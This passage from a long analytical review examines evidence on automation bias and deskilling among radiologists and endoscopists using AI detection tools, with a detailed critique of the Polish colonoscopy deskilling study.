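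The two least experienced Milan radiologists followed altered advice in 42% of readings when they saw the advice first, and the two most experienced did so in 30%. With only two people in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

### Mistakes that real tools make

Planted errors may not resemble those a working tool would make. Researchers who studied CAD, the older mammography software, avoided this problem by using the software's own failures. The main early example is a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers using CAD caught fewer of the cancers the software had not marked than readers working alone. Unlike the German experiment, it included unaided readings of the same images, but different people did the aided and unaided readings.

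In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the British trial of 50 readers with and without CAD, which had found no significant effect on average. Their analysis suggested that this average combined two opposite effects. Among the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, CAD raised sensitivity on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. The result is exploratory because the cutoffs between better and worse readers, and between easier and harder cancers, came from the analysis itself.

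This result and that of the German experiment, in which the least experienced readers did worst, can both be true. A missing prompt can only make a reader miss a cancer that the reader would otherwise have found, and the readers who would find the hardest cancers unaided are mostly the best ones. Weaker readers are more likely to be misled when the advice is wrong about something that any competent reader could see.

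Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) ran the eye-tracking experiment in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from England's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with software from Lunit. With the software, their sensitivity fell steeply on the 14 cancers that it missed. Because the same people read the same images both times, harder images or weaker readers can't explain the drop.

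Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked when reading alone, and 39% with the tool. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that false marks pose comparatively little risk, because readers treat them with healthy scepticism. But the tool also shows scores, which can be low even for a marked spot. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, and two did when they could see the scores. Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were following the tool when they cleared the woman.

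Or readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity regardless of what the tool marked. Such reluctance should also lower sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly, so the results for those cancers can help separate the explanations.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues planted no errors but also found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in Stockholm. The tool used a threshold from ordinary screening, where it matched the specificity of an average radiologist. The study readers flagged far more examinations than is usual in screening, so most disagreements were over cases that they had flagged and the tool had not. Seeing the tool's output therefore mainly gave them reasons to withdraw flags.

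The readers mostly withdrew flags when they were in doubt. Two radiologists who shared one reader position reversed 30% of their flags graded as category 3, and the other reader reversed 48%. In total, the readers reversed only seven of the flags graded 4 or 5. Reversals also varied with the signs visible on the mammogram. The table combines decisions from both reader positions, and an examination can appear under more than one sign.

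| Sign on the mammogram | Flagged without AI | Flags withdrawn with AI | Withdrawn flags that were cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 215 | 17 (8%) | 12 |
| Mass | 518 | 73 (14%) | 29 |
| Asymmetry | 166 | 34 (20%) | 4 |
| Distorted tissue | 202 | 46 (23%) | 10 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that wrong AI output changed readers' minds more often when the signs were subtle, as with distorted tissue, than when they were obvious, as with calcifications. The counts only partly support this. Readers withdrew more flags for distorted tissue, but most of those women were healthy. They rarely withdrew flags for calcifications, and were usually wrong when they did. Overall, they wrongly withdrew about 5% of flags for distorted tissue and 6% of flags for calcifications.

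The additional cancers that the readers missed with AI were disproportionately small. With AI, they recalled 119 invasive cancers of 15 mm or less, down from 134, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134. Screening is largely meant to find cancers while they are small, so the number of additional missed cancers may understate the harm.

Mean reading time also fell by 38%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite, with AI slowing readers down. The Stockholm readers had already seen the images, and nobody read the set a second time without AI, so repetition could explain some of the faster reading and some of the reluctance to flag.

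Al-Bazzaz and colleagues propose that automation bias comes in two forms. In one, the tool shifts readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity, so they make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. In the other, readers make more mistakes of both kinds because they accept bad suggestions. The researchers argue that a screening programme could use the first form deliberately, for instance to make strict and lenient readers more alike. This is reasonable if the programme has chosen the balance it wants. In Stockholm the shift prevented 71 false recalls, but readers missed a net 23 more cancers. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, so the same shift there would spare many more healthy women a recall for each cancer missed, though readers already use a stricter threshold and have less room to shift.

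### Why residents changed their ratings

The experiments described so far infer the AI's influence from changed answers, but Cîrlig and colleagues also asked residents why they changed them. Ten residents read 112 diagnostic examinations and rated each breast separately, first alone and four weeks later with BreastView, a commercial tool from the French company Gleamer. In the second session, they saw their earlier ratings beside the tool's output and could keep or change them. The tool analysed only ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray of the breast, so they sometimes had good grounds to disagree with it.

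The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and had to pick a reason for each change from a short list. They said the tool had highlighted something they had overlooked in 79 cases, and that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement in 70. They gave another or an unclear reason for the other 67. The tool is meant to help readers notice findings they have overlooked. Trusting it over one's own judgement is closer to automation bias, though it is only a bias if the reader trusted the tool more than was warranted.

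By the experts' standard, 131 of the changes improved the rating and 80 made it worse. Cîrlig and colleagues report the reasons for the changes separately from the results, so it is unclear whether residents who changed a rating out of trust went wrong more often than those who had noticed something new.

In 179 of the 216 changes, residents moved in the direction of the tool's result, down when it found nothing and up when it rated suspicion as medium or high. In 31 they moved the other way, which the tool can hardly have prompted. Residents were also looking at the images for a second time, and some changed their minds for that reason alone. If such changes were equally likely in either direction, about 31 of the 179 would have happened without the tool.

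The effect on confidence was larger. Residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. In 325 readings they changed their confidence but not the category, and in 271 of these they again answered that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. This answer doesn't fit readings in which they kept that judgement, so it was probably the closest option on the list to feeling reassured.

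With the tool, residents were highly confident in 81% of their ratings, up from 70%, but their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The tool helped more when a biopsy was in question. Residents rated 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious as category 4 or 5, up from 72%, and did not label more of the others suspicious. Because the standard was expert opinion and not a confirmed diagnosis, this gain does not show that residents found more cancers.

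Residents were easier to influence when they were unsure, as in Stockholm. They changed 27% of the ratings they had given with a confidence of two out of five, but under 4% of those with a confidence of five. Individuals also responded differently to the same tool. One resident raised 14 ratings and lowered two, while another raised seven and lowered 23. An average across readers can hide such opposite effects.

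### Ignoring correct advice

Readers can also err by rejecting correct advice, which Brady and colleagues call algorithmic aversion. Experimenters have looked for it less often than for over-reliance, but their results contain signs of it.

In the German experiment, all three groups chose a wrong category in 18 to 20% of cases in which the suggestion was right. In the main set of 40 cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so a reader who accepted all of them would have scored 70%. If the published averages hold for that set, inexperienced readers scored about 62%, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. Inexperienced readers would then have done better by accepting every suggestion. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than simply trusting the system too much or too little, because they overruled it when it was right and failed to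 overrule it when it was wrong.

The Stockholm readers added a flag in only six of 944 readings that had been negative without AI. This was largely because the tool's stricter threshold meant that it flagged few examinations the readers had not already flagged. But one reader did not act on some of the tool's correct flags. Without AI, this reader had flagged 251 examinations. The tool flagged 276, only 15 of them wrongly. At least 25 of the tool's flags must therefore have been on examinations that the reader had called normal, and at least ten of those women had cancer. With the tool's output on display, the reader changed only four negatives to positives, and so still missed at least six cancers that the tool had flagged, although the other reader may have caught them.

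In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. Under-reliance reduces this benefit, because a tool can only help in this way if readers act on marks they did not expect.

Yet radiologists in a clinic are often right to overrule the tool. Among 1,000 women screened, six of whom have cancer, a tool as sensitive and specific as the one in Stockholm would flag about four women with cancer and 39 without. A radiologist screening this population would learn that about nine in ten flags are false. In the study set, 95% of the flags were correct because half the women had cancer, so a reader who was used to overruling the tool and kept doing so would have dismissed mostly good advice.

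## Eye tracking, search experiments and clinicians' own accounts

A reader can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. The reader's answers do not distinguish these cases, but eye trackers, which record where a person looks and for how long, can help. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, an experiment with seven trainee endoscopists and four medical students, classes a miss as a "gaze error" if the person's gaze never rested on the polyp and as a "cognitive error" if it did. Clinicians should make more gaze errors if they search less thoroughly because a tool is running, and more cognitive errors if they search as usual but then defer to the tool. The distinction is imperfect because people can look straight at something without noticing it.

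### Endoscopists watching video clips

Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, studied how people watch a colonoscopy when CADe is running. They showed 29 short clips to ten novices and 11 people with endoscopy experience, who wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each. In the other 12, the software (Medtronic's GI Genius) had boxed only normal tissue, for less than a second in five clips and more than three seconds in four. Everyone watched the clips twice, three weeks apart, once with the boxes and once without. Some saw the boxes first and others second, so familiarity with the clips is less of a problem than in the mammography experiments where the AI always came second.

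| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to react to a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Cases in which participants mistook normal tissue for a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all clips | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, clips without a polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to draw a box around a polyp, far less than participants needed to react, but seeing the boxes didn't make them react faster. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the extra time checking whether the boxes were false. The boxes didn't help participants find more polyps either, but they already found 16 of the 17 unaided, which left almost no room for improvement.

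Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to box were also among the five that participants took longest to find without it. The reanalysis of the British CAD trial similarly found that many of the same cancers were difficult for both software and readers. If the polyps that CADe misses altogether are also hard for endoscopists to find, endoscopists are poorly placed to catch its failures.

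Both novices and experienced participants made more commission errors when the boxes were on, mistaking normal tissue for a polyp. In the English eye-tracking experiment, but not here, readers wrongly flagged fewer healthy mammograms with the tool, perhaps because low scores reassured them. A plain box doesn't show how suspicious the spot is. The clips may exaggerate the problem, because an endoscopist in a real examination can wash the spot or move closer before deciding.

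The glasses did not work properly for four participants who wore spectacles, so the eye-travel figures come from 17 people. Their eyes travelled about 7% less with CADe over all the clips and 11% less in the clips without a polyp. Troya and colleagues interpret this as reduced effort, with the gaze "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear". Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov made a stronger claim in a letter, writing that the result implies endoscopists look for AI markings and not for polyps. Replying for the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori more cautiously called it a possible sign of complacency.

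The stronger claim goes beyond the measurements. Participants looked at the false boxes for only 44% of the time the boxes were on screen. It is also unclear whether moving the eyes less is bad. Over a clip of the same length, a shorter gaze path means slower movement on average. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a later analysis of data from a randomised trial, linked slow eye movement with finding adenomas. The analysis suggests that endoscopists overlook small lesions when their gaze jumps across them.

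Where endoscopists look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes a study in which Lami and colleagues recorded the gaze of 18 endoscopists during two minutes of withdrawal. Those who looked more at the outer parts of the view tended to have higher polyp detection rates. If CADe keeps the gaze in the centre, that would be concerning, especially for trainees who are still learning to search. But Troya and colleagues' only evidence on where participants looked is a heat map of one novice and one experienced participant watching a single clip.

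Their article also gives no results for polyps the software failed to box, which are the ones a less active viewer would be expected to miss. The participants couldn't steer the camera, so the experiment couldn't test whether endoscopists with CADe look behind fewer folds. A study during real examinations could test this. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* tracked endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopy with a different CADe system. A trial registry lists it as completed with 52 patients.

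### Searching less when a check is coming

Second-reader mode protects against automation bias only if the radiologist's unaided first search is as careful as it would be without the software. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this condition in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019). A journal version followed in 2020, according to the research funder UKRI's project page, *Computer aided detection in mammography*.

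In one experiment, 52 non-experts each searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny specks like the calcium deposits in a breast, both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). In the CAD condition, they searched alone first and then saw the prompts. Eye tracking worked for 48 observers and showed that they covered significantly less of the image in this first search than they did without CAD. With CAD, observers found more of the targets that it marked, but their sensitivity for unmarked targets did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

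Du-Crow and colleagues found that observers searched less thoroughly, but they detected no increase in misses. The skipped areas may have held few targets that the observers would otherwise have noticed, or the increase may have been too small for the experiment to detect. The observers were untrained, so citing the result as evidence that physicians search less is an extrapolation. Radiologists' practised search routines might protect them from the effect, but radiologists also have years to learn that the software usually finds what they miss.

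If radiologists do behave this way, some studies of CAD have overstated its benefit. Suppose a reader working alone would find 80 of 100 cancers. If the reader knows that prompts will follow, they find only 75 on the first look, and the prompts raise the total to 83. Comparing the first look with the final result gives a gain of eight cancers, but the gain over reading alone is only three.

An earlier experiment did find more misses. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of observers in two studies with 47 untrained participants in all. According to Godt, in *Missing the mark*, the participants missed more of the targets that CAD had left unmarked, but the effect was clear only when CAD's main role was to detect targets rather than help diagnose them. CADe has this detection role in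 colonoscopy. Neither experiment can establish how large the effect would be in people who search medical images for a living.

### Radiologists reading with AI

Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of practising radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The 12 radiologists came from ten institutions and had four to 32 years of experience, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. They read screening mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without Transpara, a commercial tool that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

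With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They also became more accurate. *Sharper screening*, a summary of the study, gives the average area under the curve as 0.97 with AI and 0.93 without. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen woman without cancer. Yet RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports no evidence of a difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Both findings can be true because sensitivity and specificity depend only on whether a score falls above or below the recall threshold, so readers can rank women more accurately without changing many recall decisions.

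Focused attention therefore seems to have helped on average, and Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient. It was also narrower, and AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they acknowledge this may raise concerns about automation bias. Readers look longer at a cancer the tool marks, but any cancer it misses lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. An average over all the examinations can't show whether readers missed more of the cancers that the tool didn't mark.

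The balance may also differ in a screening clinic. Most marks there would be false, so the time readers spent on them would bring fewer gains than in a set where half the women had cancer.

In their English experiment, Taib and colleagues separately analysed the cancers that the AI missed. In those cases, the radiologists' gaze came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, for an average of 0.54 and 0.56 seconds respectively, according to AuntMinnie. Multiplying frequency by duration suggests that they spent about 10% less time looking with AI. Their sensitivity fell much more steeply, so they probably still looked at many of the cancers but decided not to recall the women.

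This remains an inference, because the published figures appear to be averages over whole examinations. Such averages could greatly understate the effect of a short lapse of attention at the tumour site. Readers may also have looked less closely because they had seen the images before.

Readers also spent longer on cases with more marks, taking a median of 25 seconds over cases with none and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. Checking marks takes time, and images with many marks may also be harder to read, so the difference alone does not show that readers hurried through the unmarked cases.

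### What endoscopists say about trust

Gaze data cannot explain why one clinician follows a tool and another switches it off. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. They chose people at early, middle and late career stages and spoke to each for 30 to 45 minutes about how useful the system was, how well it fitted their work and how much they trusted it.

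From their interviews, Barkun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that the software finds polyps that matter. Process trust is the belief that it fits into the work without disrupting it too much, and false alarms weaken this trust. Some studies they cite counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief. Prospective trust is confidence that later versions will be better, and it kept some sceptics using a system they thought little of. Barkun and colleagues add that these sceptics may simply not have wanted to seem opposed to progress.

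They also describe how much of the detection endoscopists hand over to the software. Some practise "primary delegation", treating an alert as the first evidence of a polyp and responding at once. Others practise "supervisory delegation", doing the searching themselves and keeping CADe as a safety net. Others ignore CADe or turn it off. None of the 13 said they relied on CADe alone.

Early-career endoscopists relied most on computer-aided detection (CADe). They often responded to every alert, including those for tiny polyps of little clinical importance, and said CADe made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists searched for polyps themselves and, after a long adjustment period, learned which alerts to ignore. Late-career endoscopists found the alerts distracting and doubted that they added much, and most had stopped using CADe. Several tried it again every few months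 but were still dissatisfied.

Barkun and colleagues suggest that cognitive changes with age may make the alerts harder for older doctors to handle, but they did not measure this. A simpler explanation is that an endoscopist who already finds nearly everything gains little from the software but still has to deal with its false alarms, so turning it off may be sensible.

If the pattern holds more widely, some doctors are at more risk than others. Those who respond to every alert have the least experience of searching without CADe, while those who have stopped using it can't lose much skill to it. But there were only a handful of people at each stage, two of the 13 were exceptions, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The eye-tracking results do not fully fit the pattern either. In the video experiment, median eye travel fell by about 8% among experienced participants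 and by 3% among novices. With so few people, this difference may be due to chance, but clinicians' accounts of how they use a tool may not match how they search.

Barkun and colleagues also think differences in how much endoscopists delegate to CADe could help explain why it raises detection more consistently in trials than in routine practice. Trial protocols keep the software in use, whereas doctors in routine practice can ignore it. Interviews can suggest this explanation, but testing it would require records of when each endoscopist had the system on and how they responded to its alerts.

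### Opinions and fears in surveys

Surveys reach more clinicians than interviews do, but they too record opinions. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes an older American survey in which 55% of radiologists thought CAD improved cancer detection and 65% thought it reassured the people reading mammograms. Some must therefore have found it reassuring without believing it improved detection. Reassurance might encourage a less careful search, but it does not prove that anyone searched less carefully or acted on the prompts. AHRQ PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015) summarises a 2012 study of missed cancers in which radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts.

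*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article, which *Nature* published on 18 June and *Scientific American* reprinted in July, attributes these figures to a survey of US health-care workers from earlier in June. It does not identify who conducted the survey, and it does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. It also does not break the physicians down by specialty, so the 77% can't be read as the view of endoscopists or radiologists. Many respondents may have had chatbots or note-taking software in mind.

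Even a well-documented survey of endoscopists would measure their worry about losing skill, not their skill. They may worry because they have noticed a decline in their own work or because they have read about one in someone else's. If experts lose skill without noticing, as some theorists expect, those who have lost the most may report no concern.

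## The Polish study of colonoscopy without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the records of Polish patients to look for a decline in how much disease clinicians find once an AI tool is off. Interviews and eye tracking can suggest that clinicians rely on a tool, but they can't show such a decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their article in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, reported the widely quoted fall in unaided ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a preprint on AI and human judgement, notes that a commentary in the same journal called the study the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with AI-related deskilling.

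Later accounts have often been less cautious. Lenharo presents the study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, though Yuichi Mori, one of its authors, told her that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

### Four centres and an on-off schedule

The four endoscopy centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in screening colonoscopy. Each began using ENDO-AID, a CADe system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study used the records of patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies, who were examined with or without AI depending on the day.

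Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from roughly three months before the centres introduced AI with those from three months after, between September 2021 and March 2022. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, so that endoscopists could get used to the system. They also excluded patients with known lesions, inflammatory bowel disease or an earlier bowel resection, and endoscopists who had not worked in both periods. This left 795 examinations from before the introduction and, from after it, 648 without AI and 734 with AI.

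The 19 endoscopists were 16 physicians and three surgeons, none of them trainees. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, which the researchers seem to have counted from graduation.

The centres never permanently removed the AI. An endoscopist working without it had probably used it a few days earlier and expected to use it again soon. The detection rates of 28.4% before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards both describe endoscopists working unaided. Rogelberg (2025), in the news article *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, mistakenly wrote that the rate fell from 28.4% with the technology to 22.4% once the endoscopists no longer had access to it. If that were right, the fall might reflect only the loss of the software's help and would not show that anyone had got worse.

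### What fell and what did not

ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a relative drop of more than a third. After adjustment for patients' sex, age and alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). This corresponds to a fall in ADR from 28.4% to about 21.5%, so adjustment made almost no difference.

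The table shows the other outcomes in examinations without AI.

| Outcome without AI | Before (795 patients) | After (648 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma or cancer (ADR) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

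*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* includes the objection that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which it describes as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy. The average fell by a fifth, as ADR did, but it varies more from patient to patient, and the decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071).

The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients and were found no less often than before. But they were rare. If the number found had also fallen by a fifth, the average would have dropped by about 0.013 per colonoscopy, and the confidence interval includes changes of up to 0.03 in either direction. The study was therefore too small to show whether endoscopists began to miss advanced adenomas, though its result is compatible with a decline confined to small growths.

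The unchanged number of adenomas per affected patient is more puzzling. If 100 patients have two adenomas each, an endoscopist who misses one adenoma in five at random still finds at least one in about 96 of them, but the average number found in those 96 patients falls from 2 to about 1.7. In Poland, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell by a fifth, while the average number among them stayed the same. This seems to fit a group in which fewer patients had adenomas, or some examinations done with much less care than others, better than a uniform decline in the ability to spot polyps. The evidence is not strong, because many patients probably had only one adenoma and the confidence interval includes a fall of about a third of an adenoma per affected patient.

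### Lower detection on AI days too

On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That rate was three percentage points higher than on days without AI and three points lower than before they began using AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adjusted odds ratio for examinations with AI, compared with the period before AI, was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02). For the difference between days with and without AI, a simple calculation from the published counts gives a range from 1.5 points in favour of no AI to 7.5 points in favour of AI.

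If the patients and the endoscopists had stayed the same, ADR should have been higher on AI days than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same system raised ADR by about a fifth in relative terms. An increase of that size would have taken the earlier rate of 28.4% to 34%, almost nine points above the 25.3% recorded on AI days. Applied to 22.4%, the rate without AI after its introduction, the same increase would give 27%, which is much closer to the recorded rate.

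The software thus seems to have raised detection about as much as usual, but from a lower baseline. A common cause, possibly one unrelated to AI, may have reduced detection on days with and without the software. Fewer adenomas among the patients or more hurried examinations would lower both rates.

Lost skill could also be the common cause, but only if endoscopists lost a skill that the software can't replace. For example, they could have become less thorough at exposing the lining behind folds, and the AI can't mark polyps that stay hidden. If they had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the AI's boxes should have made up for much of the loss on AI days. The AI-day figure is therefore evidence against the simplest version of deskilling, in which endoscopists stop noticing polyps because the software marks them first.

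Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* gives the rate on AI days as around 28%, which would remove this difficulty, but the journal article reports 186 in 734, or 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues also infer from the three rates that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has lowered the performance of the control groups.

### Where the fall was largest

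Detection fell at all four centres and in every group of endoscopists studied, but by very different amounts. Subtracting the published pre-AI counts from the totals gives the later rates for the centres.

| Group | ADR before | ADR after, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
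| Centre 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| 5 female endoscopists | 37.5% (78 of 208) | 22.4% (39 of 174) | −15.1 |
| 14 male endoscopists | 25.2% (148 of 587) | 22.4% (106 of 474) | −2.9 |
| 16 physicians | 29.7% (199 of 671) | 23.5% (135 of 574) | −6.1 |
| 3 surgeons | 21.8% (27 of 124) | 13.5% (10 of 74) | −8.3 |

The five women had been finding adenomas far more often than their male colleagues, but their detection rate fell to about the same level as the men's. Had both groups kept their earlier rates, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. The women would have examined about 26 of those patients, though they did only slightly more than a quarter of the later examinations. The men's decline could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.0 points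 to a rise of 2.3.

In a single comparison, a gap this wide between women and men would arise by chance only about once in 50 times. But the researchers also split the data by centre, specialty, indication and the patients' age and sex, so one striking difference is less surprising. They offer no reason why AI should affect women more. The women may have worked mainly at Centre 3, where the starting rate was similar to theirs. If so, the two largest falls in the table are mostly the same fall counted twice. The article does not break the endoscopists down by both sex and centre.

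The overall result depends a good deal on centre 3. At the other three centres, ADR still fell, from 24.7% to 20.2%, but a simple confidence interval for this 4.5-percentage-point decline just includes zero.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with modest adenoma detection rates had less room to fall. They also mention regression to the mean. A centre that records a very high rate in one period has usually had some luck, such as a run of patients with many adenomas, and tends to record a lower rate in the next.

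Regression to the mean can explain only part of the pattern. With 200 examinations and a rate near 30%, chance typically shifts a centre's result by about three points, but Centre 3 started 11 points above the average. Judging by how widely the four centres differed, chance differences in which patients were examined would account for roughly two of the 12 points it lost. Regression to the mean also does not explain why the centres that started low failed to rise. It could explain the overall fall only if results across the whole study happened to be unusually good in the autumn when it began.

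Results for individual endoscopists are much less reliable. Only four raised their ADR, which the researchers regard as a sign of consistency, but each endoscopist contributed an average of just 42 examinations before AI and 34 afterwards. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. His estimate is reasonable, because for an endoscopist with a true rate of 28%, 42 examinations would often give a result seven points too high or too low.

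The same objection applies less to the pooled result, because its confidence interval accounts for chance differences in which patients were included. However, the interval doesn't fully reflect the small number of doctors. As the researchers describe it, the statistical model allowed each endoscopist a different baseline but estimated one average effect of exposure for all of them. If five of the 19 account for most of the change, a study of another 19 endoscopists might find a very different result.

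### Patients, workload and time

The two groups of patients differed slightly. After the centres introduced AI, the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered detection. Over the whole study, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients. For age alone to lower ADR by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points. A three-year fall in the median age is unlikely to reflect a change that large.

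Budzyń and colleagues argue that greater use of sedation in the second period should also have raised detection. Their data barely support this, since ADR was 25.9% with sedation and 25.1% without.

Unmeasured differences between the patients are harder to dismiss. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some confounding probably remains after adjustment. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 35% of cases before AI and 40% afterwards. Among cases with a recorded reason, the mix of reasons changed little. The article reports a p value of 0.0090 for the difference in reasons, but the published counts give about 0.09, so the printed value may contain an extra zero. ADR fell in every category of reason, including cases with no recorded reason, though none of these falls was significant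 on its own.

A change in Polish health policy is a reason to suspect that the patients in the two periods differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, between 18 and 37 days after the centres introduced AI, so most of the second period fell during the suspension. The centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had less urgent complaints and fewer adenomas, but they may also have included some who would otherwise have come for screening. The study can't show which effect was larger.

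If the later patients had simply been healthier, advanced adenomas and cancers should have become rarer too. They did not, which is some evidence against a large change in the patients, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter. The unchanged rate of advanced adenomas also weakens the deskilling explanation.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have reduced detection by leaving doctors with less time or more fatigue. Fatigue would also affect AI and non-AI days alike, as it seems any explanation of the data must. But the figures do not show that anyone's total workload nearly doubled, because they count only diagnostic examinations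 and the centres had lost their screening work. Some or all of the increase may be diagnostic colonoscopies replacing screening ones.

The counts from before AI are also oddly similar across the four centres, at 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations. Four independent practices would not normally see such similar numbers of eligible patients in three months. The researchers may have collected about 200 records from each centre, though they report including all eligible examinations and attribute the later increase mainly to the suspension. If they did stop near 200, the near doubling would be weak evidence about workload. Zhou also complains that the article doesn't describe patient selection in detail or make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

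Withdrawal times would have helped to test the workload explanation, because endoscopists under pressure might withdraw the colonoscope faster and miss more adenomas without having lost any skill. The researchers had no withdrawal times because they worked from existing endoscopy reports. Even experienced endoscopists can rush. A Swiss hospital study described in NEJM Clinician secretly timed seven experienced gastroenterologists over 355 procedures and found a median withdrawal time of 4.5 minutes, well short of the six-minute minimum that American societies long recommended.

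Osmani mentions that the AI may have come with new workflows and different uses of staff and equipment, which the study did not measure. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation could have affected the results, since the first period fell mainly in autumn and the second in winter. Budzyń and colleagues kept both periods short, which reduced the risk of slow changes in practice, but a comparison of two adjacent seasons at the same centres can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed that winter.

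Zhou also doubts how far the result applies to American endoscopists, because their target ADR is 35% and the Polish rate over both periods was 25.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Polish doctors, since a quarter of their patients were 45 or younger, and adenomas are less common at that age. The ADR also fell most at the centres and among the endoscopists with the highest rates, so if the effect is real, a high ADR is no reason to assume an endoscopist is safe from it.

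### Letters to the journal

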